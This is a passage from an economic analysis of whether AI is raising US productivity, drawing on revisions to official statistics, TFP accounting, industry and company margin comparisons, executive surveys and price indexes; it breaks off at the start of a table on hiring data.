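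The productivity figures also keep changing after the first month or two. *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), from the St. Louis Fed's data service, FRED, contains the quarterly estimates as they stood in September 2025. For the five quarters from the second quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, estimates from 2026 differ from these by an average of 0.9 percentage points, up or down. Growth in the second quarter of 2024 went from 2.1% to 3.7%. Average growth over the last four of those quarters rose from 1.5% to 2.1%, an increase equal to most of the difference between growth in the slow 2010s and growth now.

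Much of that increase probably came from the hours figures rather than the output figures. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics still put growth over those four quarters at 1.5%. In March it made its yearly correction to employment and hours, which replaces survey estimates with fuller records (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out a possible flaw in those records. They come from state unemployment insurance reports, which require names and Social Security numbers, so they leave out unauthorised immigrants who are still working. If the correction wrongly removed 0.5% of all hours in a year, it would add half a percentage point to that year's productivity growth.

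### How long a real acceleration takes to detect

Suppose productivity growth steps up by one percentage point and stays there. Each quarter's figure is the new trend plus an error. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. By the usual rule of thumb, the acceleration stands out once it is two standard errors wide:

2σ/√n = 1, which rearranges to n = (2σ)².

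With σ at 2.5 points, that takes 25 quarters, or a little over six years.

The actual series gives a better estimate of σ. The table combines growth rates from a copy of the official data in *Nonfarm Productivity*, from the data vendor Convex, with newer figures from FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) and the December release. All are in per cent at an annual rate.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
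|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | | | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| 2023 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 2025 | −0.9 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 2026 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | |

These 17 figures have a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a one-point acceleration would take 15 quarters to detect. If the sample starts in early 2021 instead, it includes the swings of the pandemic recovery, including a fall of 4.9% in the first quarter of 2022. The standard deviation then rises to 2.66 points, and detection would take 28 quarters.

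(The table mixes estimates made at different times. The Bureau now calls 4.9% the highest rate since 2020, which can only be true if it has since lowered both the 5.0% for 2023 and the 5.2% for 2025.)

Even 15 quarters of data would give only a 50% chance of detecting the acceleration, because if the true acceleration is exactly two standard errors, random error will push the estimate below that threshold half the time. An 80% chance takes about 30 quarters.

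#### Errors that reverse

In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because many errors cancel out. A manufacturer might ship a large order on 2 October instead of 28 September, or a statistician might miss some sales in one quarter and catch them in the next. Growth then looks too low in the first quarter and too high in the second, and the average of the two is right.

Suppose every error is of this kind. Let e be the error in the level of productivity, independent from one quarter to the next. Measured growth in a quarter, at an annual rate, is the trend plus 4 times the change in e. When you average n quarters, all the errors in the middle drop out and only the first and last remain:

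average growth = trend + 4(e_n − e_0)/n.

The standard error is now σ/n instead of σ/√n, where n is the number of quarters, so it shrinks much faster as n grows. With σ at 1.94, two standard errors equal one point when n = 2σ, or about 4 quarters.

The table shows some sign of reversal within the year, but not from one quarter to the next. Since 2023, growth has averaged about 0.3% in first quarters and 4.7% in third quarters. The Bureau seasonally adjusts its figures, so this gap shouldn't appear. It could be due to imperfect adjustment or, with only four years of data, chance. Either way, third-quarter growth of 4.9% is about what the previous three years would suggest. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 was also 4.9%, and growth then averaged 1.3% over the next three quarters.

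Adding up growth over four quarters, from each fourth quarter through the following third quarter, removes this pattern. Growth over the last four such years was 3.1%, 2.9%, 2.5% and 2.2% (2.4% after the latest revisions). These figures have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, whereas independent errors would produce one of about 1.0. Four figures are too few to be sure, so detecting a one-point acceleration could take anywhere from one year to four. The pattern is also a reason to ignore the quarterly rate and watch growth over the year.

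The wait gets much longer for smaller effects.

| Acceleration | Wait if errors are independent | Wait if errors fully reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 15 quarters | 4 quarters |
| 0.7 points, the pickup since the 2010s | 31 quarters | 6 quarters |
| 0.33 points, the gain implied by hours saved | 135 quarters | 12 quarters |

If the errors are independent, an effect as large as the one workers report would take 34 years to stand out in the national figures. The lack of a visible AI effect in those figures so far suggests that the effect isn't huge, but it is weak evidence of anything else.

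The pickup is probably real. Growth has averaged 2.5% over the 17 quarters in the table, one percentage point above the 2007–19 rate. The difference is just over two standard errors, but economists chose mid-2022 as the starting point after seeing the data. These figures can't show why growth changed.

### Did the pickup start too early to be AI?

Syverson dates the productivity pickup to mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. He notes that its timing better fits the rise in job changes and new businesses that began during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve also find that the recent improvement mostly predates generative AI. They find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, though they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

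AI could still have taken over from whatever started the pickup in productivity growth. Syverson allows for this, and thinks AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the pickup lasts. But if AI were now adding a lot, growth should have risen again as more firms began to use it. Instead, year-over-year growth has held steady or slipped since 2023, while AI use has multiplied. AI could still be adding a lot if the other causes were fading about as fast as its contribution was growing, but nobody has shown this.

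#### The split between capital and TFP

TFP growth has slowed as well. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labour productivity in private nonfarm business rose 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. Most of the slowdown came from TFP, whose growth fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. In 2025, more capital per hour contributed 0.9 percentage points and a more skilled workforce contributed 0.4 (the parts don't sum to 2.2% because of rounding).

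TFP growth looks stronger over a longer period. It rose from 0.6% a year in 2007–2019 to 1.0% a year in 2019–2025, while labour productivity growth rose from 1.5% to 2.2%. TFP therefore accounts for a little over half of the pickup in labour productivity growth, and capital and skills account for the rest.

The data-centre boom is hard to find in these accounts. Capital input grew 2.7% in 2025, the same as in 2024. Even enormous investment can add slowly to a capital stock that includes every office and factory in the country. The 2025 estimate is also rough because it uses six types of capital instead of the usual 90, so it can't separate servers, which lose value within a few years, from machines that last for decades. A more detailed estimate may give servers more weight, which would raise capital's contribution and lower TFP.

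#### The hoarded-labour account

The most sceptical reading comes from Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to return, and have been shrinking that surplus ever since. Output per hour rises when a firm stops paying for idle hours, even without new technology.

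Luck gives three largely independent pieces of evidence. Compared with 2013–19, output growth hardly changed, while annual growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points, enough to account for the whole pickup in TFP. In the late-1990s boom, by contrast, output growth rose from 3% to 5% a year. He also cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder, which shows TFP growing by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

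He then compares industries and finds that growth in hours slowed most after 2021 in those that had kept the most surplus workers through that year. Six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted neither which industries cut back on labour nor where productivity sped up through 2024.

The industry comparison is good evidence that AI did not cause the pickup, but it doesn't separate the four explanations for AI's small impact, because all four predict the same result. In 2024 fewer than one firm in ten used AI to produce goods or services, so there was little effect to find with any measure of exposure.

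The growth accounting depends on the baseline. Compared with 2007–19 instead of 2013–19, output growth rose from 2.1% to 2.7% a year while growth in hours barely moved, from 0.6% to 0.5%, so almost all of the pickup in productivity growth came from faster output growth. Neither baseline is clearly right, since the longer one includes the financial crisis and the shorter one leaves it out.

A bigger problem with hoarding as the full explanation is that letting surplus workers go should only return productivity to its old path. Productivity is now about 5% higher than if it had kept growing at the previous cycle's rate since 2019. Either something else has raised it, or firms are now working their remaining staff unusually hard, as the San Francisco Fed's measure suggests. In the second case, the gains should disappear when firms start hiring again.

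Misreading the productivity statistics would be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office added an assumption about AI's productivity benefits to its forecast for the first time in February 2026. CSIS estimates that if all of the recent acceleration in productivity proved temporary, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years.

### Signs of AI in particular industries

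National averages mix industries that use AI a lot with industries that barely use it, so any effect should be easier to find by comparing industries. Syverson compared sectors by their firms' use of AI in 2025. He calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of hours worked, then measured how that contribution changed from 2007–19 to 2019–25. The heaviest users of AI are information, finance and professional services, and the lightest are mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants.

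Productivity accelerated more in sectors that used more AI, but the relationship was weak enough to be chance. With around 20 sectors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Retail is the main exception, since it uses little AI but accelerated a great deal. Without it, the correlation more than doubles and is much less likely to be chance. Syverson describes leaving retail out as living dangerously, and he is right to be wary, because retail is a very large sector and its acceleration shows how much productivity can change without AI. The periods are also a problem, because heavy users of AI tend to be heavy users of cloud software and remote work, which could have raised their productivity in 2020 or 2021.

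The FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector (publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres) rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector's average since 2010 is 7.7%, so this was 6 percentage points above its usual growth. If the sector makes up about 5% of the economy, those 6 points added 0.3 points to national growth.

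Some of that probably comes from selling AI rather than using it. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew by around $10 billion over the same year, or $40 billion at an annual rate, which is nearly 3% of a $1.5 trillion sector. The company spent much of that money on computing, and statisticians may not class all of it under information, but one company could plausibly explain a good part of the excess. Such gains are real, as they were for computer makers in the 1990s, but they don't show that banks or insurers are benefiting from the technology.

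More detailed figures for 2025 are just as mixed. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), software publishers had the largest productivity gain of 30 service industries, at 12.9%, up from 4.0% the year before. Their output rose 12.1% while hours fell slightly. The reliability explanation predicts a large gain there because code is easy to check, but software publishers have averaged 9.7% a year since 1987, so 2025 was a good year but not unprecedented. Productivity rose 3.2% in commercial banking, slightly above its long-run rate, and fell 0.2% in engineering services. It fell 10.8% in wired telecommunications, which is also part of the information sector, and rose 11.3% in railways, presumably for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

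The Bureau has stopped publishing productivity figures for the accounting, tax preparation and bookkeeping industry because its source data changed. That industry would have been an especially useful comparison with software, because it consists of office work with text and numbers, where errors are costly.

#### TFP by industry

Industry TFP figures include purchased services as well as capital among the inputs, so an industry can't raise its TFP just by outsourcing work. The table gives TFP growth in 2024, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity and related data, 2024* (2025), for the three heaviest and three lightest users of AI on Syverson's ranking.

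| Industry | Use of AI | TFP growth, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | High | 0.8% |
| Finance and insurance | High | −0.8% |
| Professional and technical services | High | 1.2% |
| Mining | Low | 0.9% |
| Construction | Low | 1.2% |
| Accommodation and food services | Low | 0.3% |

The heavy users averaged 0.4% and the light users 0.8%. Retail beat all of them with 6.0%.

Professional and technical services did better over a longer period, with TFP growing by 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025) attributes most of the improvement in national TFP since the previous cycle to them. This is the best evidence in the TFP data for an effect of AI, since consultants, lawyers and programmers-for-hire do the kind of work that language models are good at. But TFP in mining grew just as fast, and the figures start three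 years before ChatGPT's release. Annual growth rates for professional services would show whether the improvement came before or after 2023.

The figures for 2025 came out on 20 November 2026. TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, or 12 of 19 if manufacturing is counted once instead of three times. So fewer industries were becoming more efficient while AI use was spreading quickly. Wholesale trade isn't one of the heaviest users of AI, and its TFP had fallen by 1.2% in 2024, which gives some idea of how much one industry can swing from year to year.

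### The pattern that would separate the explanations

The most informative result would be faster growth in both labour productivity and TFP in industries that use more AI, after adding back the investment that the accounts leave out. Each of these conditions would rule out another explanation for the growth.

If labour productivity grows faster in industries that use more AI but TFP does not, the heavy users have bought more equipment, software or outside services per worker, and their output has risen no more than those purchases would normally imply. This is compatible with overstated capability and with the early stages of diffusion lag. If TFP also grows faster in those industries, AI is raising output where it is used, which is hard to reconcile with overstated capability. AI's small effect on the whole country would then mostly reflect how few industries use it heavily, as diffusion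 lag and the reliability threshold predict.

The adjustment matters because uncounted investment can hide the pattern completely. For example, suppose consultancies use AI heavily and their true productivity grows by 3%, but their uncounted spending on reorganisation rises by 2% of output in the same year. Their measured growth is about 1%. Hotels, which use no AI and have nothing to reorganise, also grow by 1%. AI seems to make no difference in the published figures, but adding back the hidden investment puts the consultancies two points ahead. If the pattern appears only after this step, measurement failure explains a large part of AI's small measured impact. If it still doesn't appear, the only remaining way measurement failure could be the explanation is that deflators are missing better or cheaper output.

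Statisticians don't yet count the hours that firms in each industry spend on training and redesign, which the adjustment requires. Without that count, a flat relationship between AI use and productivity does little to show which explanation is right.

A fair test would also compare each industry with its own past, since the information industry would otherwise rank near the top in almost any year. It would leave out companies that sell AI. It would also measure AI adoption before the period of growth, because an industry that is doing well has more money to spend on AI. Sorting industries by how easily people can check their work, as well as by how much AI they use, would help test the reliability explanation. If the gains appeared only where checking is easy, even among industries that all use AI heavily, the reliability threshold would be the better explanation. If the gains depended on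 how long ago each industry reorganised, that would favour diffusion lag.

Such a comparison could yield a result within a few years if the gap is large. In 2024, TFP growth varied across the 19 industries with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. If you split the industries into halves by how heavily they use AI, a one-point gap in average growth between the halves would take about three years of data to reach two standard errors, and a half-point gap about twelve, assuming that good and bad years are independent. An acceleration of the same size would be detectable at least as quickly in the national figure, but a recession or a burst of hiring that hits every industry equally would cancel out of the comparison, and the result would provide some evidence about the cause.

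## Reading company earnings and prices

A firm that saves money with AI can keep the savings as profit or lower its prices. Profits and prices are best read together, because a gain missing from one may show up in the other.

A design agency with sales of $10 million and costs of $9 million has a profit margin (profit as a share of sales) of 10%. If AI cuts its costs by $500,000 and it leaves its prices alone, profit rises to $1.5 million and the margin to 15%. If competition instead forces it to pass the whole saving on to its clients, sales fall to $9.5 million, profit stays at $1 million, and the margin rises only to 10.5%. Anyone who looked only at margins would then conclude that AI had done almost nothing, although clients now pay 5% less for the same work.

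Company accounts are a partial but independent check on measurement failure, because they record sales, wages and profits in dollars that aren't adjusted for inflation. A faulty deflator can make a country look less productive than it is, but it doesn't change the profit a firm reports.

The gains that price deflators miss are mostly those that go to customers. If a company keeps its prices and does the same work in fewer hours, productivity rises in the official figures. Statisticians miss the gain when the price falls or the work improves and their price index doesn't reflect the change. In a competitive industry, margins should therefore stay flat whether statisticians are missing AI's gains or AI's capability is overstated.

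The J-curve also appears in company accounts, because accountants treat most spending on training and reorganisation as an expense in the year it occurs. Suppose the insurance broker from the earlier example has no costs except $6 million in wages. While ten of its staff reorganise the firm, profit falls from $4 million to $3 million, then rises to $5.5 million in year 3. In year 2, a shareholder couldn't tell the reorganisation from a failed project.

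| Explanation | Margins at firms using AI | Revenue per worker | Gap between firms | Prices of services AI might do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | Flat, or lower by the cost of AI | Little change | No wider because of AI | Little change |
| Reliability threshold | Higher where checking is cheap | Higher where checking is cheap | Wide between kinds of work, narrow within them | Fall where checking is cheap |
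| Diffusion lag | Lower during reorganisation, then higher | Rises first at early reorganisers | Widens, then narrows | Fall late, once rivals catch up |
| Measurement failure | Flat if customers get the gain | Looks too low after adjustment with a faulty index | No clear prediction | Fall on customers' bills but not in official indexes |

### Margins outside the technology giants

Torsten Slok wrote in Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* (24 October 2026) that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". He split the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, into the Magnificent Seven and the other 493. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising for the seven and flat for the rest. In July, Fortune (2026) had reported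 that margins at the seven rose from around 15% to 25% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, while margins at the others stayed around 10%.

Workers say AI saves them 2.2% of all working hours. If wages are 30% of a typical firm's sales, and the firm turned every saved hour into lower costs, it would save 0.66% of sales before paying for the AI. A 10% margin would rise to 10.7% at most, which would be hard to distinguish from no change in a chart of company profits. The flat line does rule out a large gain that firms have kept. If AI had cut their wage bills by a fifth, margins would have risen by six points unless customers got the benefit or other costs went up.

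Margins also change for reasons other than AI. *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) reports that health-care margins have halved since 2015, while consumer-staples margins have stayed near 6%. Whatever halved health-care margins could easily hide a small benefit from AI.

The AI boom affects even companies that don't use AI. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, estimates that gains in AI-related shares added 0.4 percentage points to American consumer spending growth over the past year. That extra spending helps retailers even if they don't use AI. He also attributes higher long-term interest rates partly to borrowing for AI projects, and those rates hurt firms with debts.

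A more basic limitation is that Slok's comparison doesn't sort companies by how much they use AI. The seven include Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, which sell chips, computing or AI models, so their profits partly measure what other companies pay for AI. And the S&P 500 contains few young firms, where the first gains should appear if diffusion lag is the explanation. Lichtenberg reports that Slok observed, from Ramp's data, that venture-backed companies are spending more and more on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Slok says large mainstream companies are pulling back and treating tokens as a cost to control.

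That pullback would fit the explanation that AI's capability has been overstated, but it is hard to reconcile with the Census Bureau's figures, which show the share of large firms using AI rising until October. Both could be accurate if companies are giving AI to more staff while moving them to cheaper models. Slok says mainstream companies don't need the latest model.

Slok has explained the flat margins in two ways. In July he told Fortune that regulation, data protection and the work of fitting AI into existing processes were slowing the gains, which is a diffusion-lag explanation. TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026) reports that in October he compared AI to a calculator and argued that it doesn't understand trust, accountability or unwritten rules. That argument is closer to overstated capability, and the chart is equally consistent with both explanations.

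Analysts' profit forecasts don't show a payoff for the 493 either. Apollo's *No Impact of AI Expected for Corporate Earnings Outside Tech* reports that since the American tariff announcements of April 2025, expected earnings have risen a lot for the seven and hardly changed for the rest. Slok concludes that investors see no benefit from AI outside technology, but analysts would make the same forecasts if they expected competition to force companies to pass the benefit on to customers.

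#### A study that found wider margins

Jeremy Pearce, an economist at the New York Fed, found a more positive result in a broader set of public companies. Their real revenue per worker grew by 2.2% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.7% from 2010 to 2019 (Nordqvist 2026, *Higher revenue per worker leaves the wage question unanswered*). Operating margins, the share of revenue left after operating expenses, rose from roughly 16% to 18%.

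The two results may be compatible. Pearce weighted companies by sales, so the largest companies affect his average most. If the Magnificent Seven made an eighth of the sales in his sample, a ten-point rise in their margins would lift the average by 1.25 points, more than half of the increase he found, even with no change in other companies' margins. His sample leaves out finance, which uses AI heavily, and his comparison starts in 2019, well before generative AI could have affected margins.

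Margins can also widen without better technology. The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) notes that workers' share of output falls when productivity, prices or both grow faster than wages. A company that raises its prices by more than its wages earns a wider margin without producing more.

Revenue per worker is a flawed measure because a company can raise it by moving work outside the firm. Nordqvist gives the example of outsourcing, and AI can have the same effect. Suppose a firm with 100 employees and $10 million in sales replaces 20 of them, who cost $2 million, with AI services that also cost $2 million. Revenue per worker rises from $100,000 to $125,000, but the firm's profit doesn't change. Adjusting revenue per worker for inflation also requires a price index, which removes the independence that makes company accounts useful, whereas margins can be calculated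 without one.

#### Which firms are pulling ahead

If diffusion lag is the explanation, the gap between firms that have reorganised around AI and similar firms that haven't should grow. Published comparisons mostly don't group firms by whether they have reorganised. Slok (2026) shows in *Still Waiting for AI to Trickle Down* that revenue per employee is rising at the Magnificent Seven and falling at small listed companies, but he also points out that higher interest rates are hurting financially weaker firms. Pearce found that companies with higher research spending had larger margin gains afterwards, but could not explain why.

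A fair comparison would use firms in the same industry, with similar size and margins before 2023, and sort them by when they reorganised. It would also track the industry's total profit and prices, because a firm can widen its lead by taking customers from competitors, without any overall gain. Even if AI works well, the early firms' lead in margins should eventually shrink as slower firms catch up and competition turns the savings into lower prices. Someone who first compared margins ten years from now might therefore find no difference.

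### What executives say

Executives can see gains that haven't reached the accounts yet, and they don't need a deflator to judge their own firm. But they have reasons to sound optimistic to investors.

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) used 490,000 transcripts of earnings calls from 5,198 American public companies between 2000 and 2025. On these calls, managers discuss quarterly results with analysts. The researchers pulled out every sentence with a word such as "productive" or "efficiency", along with the sentences on either side. They then used a small language model to discard false matches, such as a "productive meeting", and record whether the speaker mentioned AI, whether productivity was rising or falling, and whether the change had already happened. This left about 911,000 sentences.

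By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of executives' sentences about productivity mentioned AI, up from almost none before ChatGPT. About 95% of these were about the future, compared with about three quarters of the sentences that didn't mention AI. The sentences that mentioned AI were therefore only about a fifth as likely to be about the past or present.

The pattern was the same in 2023 and 2025. If AI's benefits arrived two years after a firm adopted it, companies should have reported results by 2025 for some of what they promised in 2023. But more companies were also starting to talk about AI, and newcomers naturally start with their plans, so the average could stay at 95% even as early adopters began reporting results. Tracking the companies that first mentioned AI in 2023 would settle this. If they still talk almost entirely about the future in 2027, a short lag will seem unlikely.

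One of the researchers, Aakash Kalyani, expects AI to take much longer to spread. He told Lichtenberg (2026), for *Fed study*, that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread, and that three to five "would be a huge change". He trusts what companies do more than what they say, and companies that speak well of AI have raised their investment. However, much of that increase comes from the largest technology firms building data centres. They would build them if they expected to sell a lot of AI, whether or not their customers profited from it.

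#### Surveys of results

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. In the revised paper, 89% reported that AI had no effect on labour productivity over three years, and more than 90% reported none on employment, according to People Matters.

These answers are some evidence against measurement failure as the explanation. If AI had raised output per hour by 10% at most firms and the national statistics had missed it, the people running those firms should have noticed. But few chief executives could detect a 0.5% gain in a business whose sales move by several per cent a year for other reasons. Gains at a minority of firms would also raise the average. If 11% of firms gained 5% each and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.55%.

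Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore become extra output, and the other half a smaller workforce. To sell the extra output, many firms would have to lower their prices or improve what they sell. Even if the forecast comes true, some of the benefit will go to customers rather than to profits.

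McKinsey's annual survey is more positive. McKinsey senior partner Dan Tinkoff told ITPro that 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% of organisations reported that it had added anything to their profit before interest and taxes. The survey ran online in May and June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. More than a third of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

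Differences between the surveys may explain why 37% see a benefit in McKinsey's when only about one executive in ten saw any effect in the other. McKinsey's is a few months newer, includes people at all levels of seniority, and leans towards large companies, where at least one project has probably paid off. It also counts "any" contribution, so a bank that earns $10 billion and saves $1 million on its help desk can truthfully say yes. Companies can also profit by winning a competitor's customers, so even an accurate 37% wouldn't show that the economy had gained.

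The gap between 80% and 37% has several possible causes. Employees may overestimate how much time they save, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, or spend the saved time on something their employer doesn't profit from. The saving may also be too small to notice in the accounts. The consultancy Accenture blames companies for changing their processes too slowly, according to ITPro. That may be right, though consultancies earn money by helping companies change their processes.

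*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) also found that the share of large organisations expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If diffusion lag explains AI's small measured impact, profits at the large organisations now deploying agents more widely should begin to grow faster than at similar companies that held back.

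### Does cheap output erase its own gains?

Serdar Ozkan, who co-wrote the earnings-call study, suggested to Lichtenberg that AI may already be producing gains that the statistics can't show. When anyone can make marketing material or an animation with a keystroke, those things become abundant and lose value, so the gain in quantity and the fall in price cancel out.

They cancel in dollars, but whether they cancel in real output depends on the price index. Suppose the price of a translation falls by 80% and customers respond by ordering two and a half times as many.

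| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per document | $100 | $20 |
| Documents translated | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Spending | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Real output, correct price index | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Real output, unchanged price index | $100,000 | $50,000 |

With a correct index, real output is $50,000 ÷ 0.2 = $250,000, or 2.5 times what it was. If the index doesn't move, output appears to halve. If the translators' hours have also halved, their true productivity is five times what it was, but the official productivity figure is unchanged.

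An index could fail in this way if statisticians follow the same agencies from year to year. The surviving agencies may still charge $100 for careful legal translation while most customers move to a new service that charges $20. Each price stays constant, so the index records no fall unless the statisticians treat the two services as versions of the same product.

But an error in measuring translation doesn't always cause an error in GDP. GDP counts final products, meaning those that households, governments and foreigners buy, or that firms buy as investment. Suppose a publisher pays for translation and sells the finished book. If statisticians miss a fall in the translator's price, they think the publisher is producing the same book with far less translation. They underestimate the translator's productivity and overestimate the publisher's, and the two errors cancel in GDP. Firms buy a large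 part of all translation, legal work, design and marketing, so much of what Ozkan describes would distort comparisons between industries without hiding growth in GDP.

The statistics truly miss a gain when a final buyer pays less or gets something better and the index doesn't show it. They also miss it when people stop paying altogether, as when a family uses a free chatbot to translate a letter. The size of the paid part is easy to bound:

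missed growth ≈ share of final spending affected × price fall that the index misses.

Statisticians would have to miss price falls of 10% a year across a tenth of all final spending to understate annual growth by one percentage point. They could miss falls that large in a few services, but if prices fell that much across a tenth of the economy, people would probably notice the difference on their bills.

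In one version of Ozkan's argument, no output is missing from the statistics. Suppose the index is right and translation shrinks from 1% of the economy to 0.5%. The country has more translation than before, and the statistics record the increase. But the next doubling of translators' productivity will add only about half as much to national growth, however well it is measured, because people now spend a larger share of their money on things AI hasn't made cheaper.

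We can tell the two apart by counting units of work, such as documents translated, contracts reviewed or customer queries resolved. If the count is rising much faster than official real output, and quality has held up, the price index is missing some of the fall in prices. If the count and real output rise together while spending falls, the activity is only becoming a smaller part of the economy. Counts are less useful for marketing, because companies may run five times as many advertisements to compete for the same customers and end up with roughly the same sales as before.

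### What prices show so far

A fall in costs should eventually lower prices, and economists can write the connection as an equation. If profit counts as a payment to capital, then for any industry

growth in output price = average growth in input prices − growth in TFP,

with each input weighted by its share of costs. When an industry's inputs cost the same as last year and it charges 3% less, its TFP must have risen by about 3%. The catch is that statisticians calculate TFP with the same price indexes, so a price fall that they miss disappears from both sides.

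So far, AI's clearest effect on prices has been to raise them. Carollo and colleagues found that prices have risen for goods that data centres need, such as memory chips. Software prices have risen too, perhaps partly because vendors have added AI features. Together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

High memory chip prices show that companies are building data centres quickly, but they are little evidence of whether AI helps the people who use it. Software prices are more informative. Suppose a program's price rises by 5%, but its new AI features make it worth 8% more to buyers. After adjusting for quality, the price has fallen by almost 3%, but an index that ignores the features will report a 5% increase. This error affects GDP because firms' software purchases count as investment. If those purchases are 2.5% of GDP, missing an 8% improvement lowers measured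 growth for the year by 0.2 percentage points. If few buyers want the features, though, the index is right to report a 5% increase.

Overall inflation is a poor guide to which of the four explanations is right, because rising inflation during a building boom is compatible with all of them. Kevin Warsh, now chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote in 2025 that AI would be a "significant disinflationary force". Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026) reports that Alberto Musalem, president of the St. Louis Fed, replied in effect that the central bank shouldn't count on it. Both could be right, because spending on data centres raises demand immediately, while any savings for the users of AI come later.

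#### Prices in industries that use AI heavily

Evidence from two economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces America's GDP figures, looks much more favourable to AI. In *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compared the heaviest users of AI among 61 private industries with the rest. They estimated how much each group's price growth in 2022 and 2023 differed from what its record since 1997 would suggest. Relative to the other industries, prices in the AI-intensive group grew about two percentage points a year more slowly than that record would suggest. Wages and materials also contributed less to the group's price growth.

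The effect is too large and too early to be mainly due to AI. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and in September 2023 fewer than 4% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. Even if the share was higher in these industries and firms using AI made 10% of sales there, their prices would have had to grow 20 percentage points a year more slowly than other firms' prices to lower average price growth by two points. Customers would have noticed a gap that large.

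A more likely cause is the burst of inflation in those years. Energy, food and freight costs jumped, and these matter much more to farms, factories and hauliers than to software companies and consultancies. In the raw averages, prices rose 5.6% a year in the industries that used less AI and 2.3% in those that used more. Highfill and Samuels got a similar result when they sorted industries by their use of AI in 2018, long before today's models. That suggests the gap reflects differences between the industries that have little to do with generative AI. Highfill and Samuels make no claim about cause, and they call for measures of what each industry spends on AI and for deflators that hold AI's quality constant.

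Highfill and Samuels estimate that in 2022 and 2023, labour's share of costs fell more in the AI-intensive industries than in the others, while the shares going to capital and materials rose. Capital's share includes profit, so firms in those industries may have kept some gains as profit. But it also includes the cost of equipment and software, and Highfill and Samuels couldn't tell which kind of capital accounted for the rise.

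#### The price of a finished job

Translation, legal work, design and customer support would give a sharper test than whole industries. Highfill and Samuels measured AI use for only 19 broad sectors, which put translators in the same group as engineers. The test also needs the price of a finished job. Suppose a lawyer charges $400 an hour and AI cuts a contract review from ten hours to four. The client's bill falls from $4,000 to $1,600, but an index of hourly rates doesn't change. Producer price indexes, which track what sellers receive, would help with these services only where they track the price of a fixed piece of work of constant quality.

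If the reliability threshold explains AI's small impact, such prices should fall furthest where customers can see at once whether the work is good, which might include simple illustrations and routine support questions, and least in work such as contract review. Competition should eventually push prices down by about as much as firms save, and those savings depend heavily on the cost of checking. In the earlier example of the contract summary, with an AI that is right 95% of the time, a $100 check left a saving of only 10% on the lawyer's $120. With a $28 check, the average cost including repairs drops to 2 + 28 + 0.05 × 120 = $36, a saving of 70%.

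If diffusion lag explains the small impact, new firms built around AI should cut prices first and established firms should follow. If AI's capability has been overstated, neither group's prices should fall unusually compared with those of services that pay similar wages but use little AI. If customers' bills fall steeply while the official price indexes stay level, the indexes are mismeasuring those services, and the services' share of final spending determines how much growth the error could hide.

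## Reading hiring data

Firms count workers and hours, so employment figures don't need a price index. They also come out quickly, and researchers can split them by age and occupation. But a firm can stop hiring for many reasons, such as what its managers have read about AI rather than any effect AI has had at the firm.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for exposed occupations, meaning those with many tasks that a language model could do or speed up.

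| Explanation | Vacancies and entry-level hiring | Layoffs | Wages | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated capability | No lasting fall; cuts made on expectations reverse | None that last | Little change | Longer for remaining staff where firms cut too far |
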